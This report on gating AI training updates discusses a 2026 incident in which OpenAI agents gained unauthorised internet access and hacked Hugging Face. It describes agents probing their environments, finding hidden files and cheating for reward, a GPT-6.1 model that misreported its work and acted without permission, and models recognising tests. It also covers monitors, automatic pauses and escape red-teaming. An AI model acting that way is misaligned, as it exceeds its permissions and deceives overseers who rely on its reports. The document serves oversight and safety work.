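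The tests added to the danger by including tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to increasingly risky strategies. A gate set should therefore contain few tasks without a known solution, and a model should be able to stop and report a broken task without losing points. OpenAI is adding graders that reward this in training.

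The incident also provides a real example of harmful drift. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files or probe the system around a task became more common, and the training rewarded some of this cheating. OpenAI found the trend only when it reviewed the run afterwards, using monitors it had improved for the purpose. A gate that measured such behaviour at each checkpoint might have stopped the drift.

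Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several direct warnings. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company began stopping the evaluations. The people leading the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. Evidence from outside the gate's tests therefore needs to quickly reach someone who can stop the run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

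### Containing candidates during tests

Frequent testing increases the risk. If every test had a 0.1% chance of causing harm outside the test environment, a run with 500 gate decisions would have a 39% chance of causing at least one incident. Developers can reduce this risk by arranging the tests in order of danger:

1. The candidate answers questions without any tools.
2. It uses tools in a closed environment, while a monitor watches and can stop it.
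3. It does a small amount of real work with narrow permissions.

A candidate that fails early never reaches the more dangerous tests. The closed environment has to withstand the candidate's actual abilities, so developers need to test the environment as well as the model.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy and held back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes new monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Unclear evidence therefore counts against the model, as in a non-inferiority test. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation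 needed to run the models it covers.

Many experiments with OpenAI's Astra models remained on hold in August until they could move to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work in the move. This order suits a gated training programme, because developers cannot approve updates while the tests that gate them are on hold.

A developer can also test new safeguards on past incidents. Before bringing back a paused internal model for long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. This is a useful check for repeated failures, but new kinds of failure would be a harder test because the company knew about these cases when it improved the safeguards.

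### Blocking a release or blocking an update

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause in training that month, which concerned other models.

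This was a gate on release, although it compared a candidate with an incumbent much as an update gate does. The two kinds of gate control different things:

| | Release gate | Update gate |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Who can use the model | Which weights training continues from |
| After a failure | The model stays inside the company | Training returns to the incumbent |
| What it leaves open | Internal use and further training | Harm during training and testing |

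OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model, the version from before this release's reinforcement learning, for more reinforcement learning and for future GPT-6 models. Returning to it discards the training done since, as an update gate would, but only after a very long interval. The problems could recur if they came from the rewards used in that training and the same rewards are used again, and they would remain if they were already in the base model. The release decision alone doesn't show where they came from.

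### Safety cases for training runs

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to justify decisions about dangerous systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies the idea before deployment, to the decision to continue a reinforcement-learning run. The company is still working towards full safety cases, because each increase in a model's abilities can bring new behaviour that makes a rigorous argument difficult.

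The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed measures:

- **Training tasks:** developers look for tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them.
- **Thresholds:** they track whether models recognise tests, and set levels that block further progress.
- **Hidden reasoning:** automated graders cannot see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training does not teach the model to hide bad intentions from monitors.
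- **Records:** they store transcripts of the agents' work in a form that nobody can later change.
- **Automatic pauses:** a serious alert calls a member of staff and stops the affected run before it can do harm.

These measures cover much of what a gate needs besides statistics. The thresholds set a rule in advance, the permanent records make it harder to hide a failure, and an automatic pause limits the harm from a candidate that is still training. A pause does not change the weights, so developers still have to decide whether to resume from them or return to earlier ones.

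The September proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI had described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the closed training environment, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, presents the stronger defences as the basis for resuming frontier training.

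A review between stages happens less often than an update gate, and a model may change many times within the research stage. But the company also says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If it discards weights when that evidence is lacking, the requirement works as an update gate.

### Checks by outside evaluators

Developers who write the rules, run the tests and decide on exceptions are largely checking their own work. Embedded assessments bring in independent evaluators to work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples from 2026. In March, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying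 the Hugging Face incident.

The second investigation had serious limits. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI had also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and the last days before the company discovered what its agents were doing.

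Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affects their conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to such assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement.

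Embedded evaluators could check facts about an update gate that a published score does not reveal, such as whether each threshold was set before the test, how many candidates were rejected and whether any exceptions went unrecorded. This takes staff time and may expose trade secrets, and it works only if the company lets the evaluators see the records they ask for.

### Rules agreed in advance with a regulator

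Medical software already has a legal procedure for approving the rules before the updates exist. When Feng and colleagues ran their simulations, the US Food and Drug Administration had only proposed this. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

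- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version against set criteria and install it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can install updates that follow it without submitting each one for review. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. This arrangement is a form of the external enforcement that Wang and colleagues suggest, because the manufacturer cannot relax the rule on its own when a promising update fails.

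The procedure suits a program with a narrow purpose, such as detecting one disease in one type of scan, because the manufacturer can say in advance what will change and which errors matter. A general language model has many uses, and an update meant to improve one can affect the others, so a comparable plan would need limits on many kinds of behaviour.

Even for a narrow device, the protocol should keep the originally approved version in the comparison to prevent bio-creep. It could also limit errors over the whole life of the device. Wu and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues' method can do this if its window for counting bad approvals covers the entire run.
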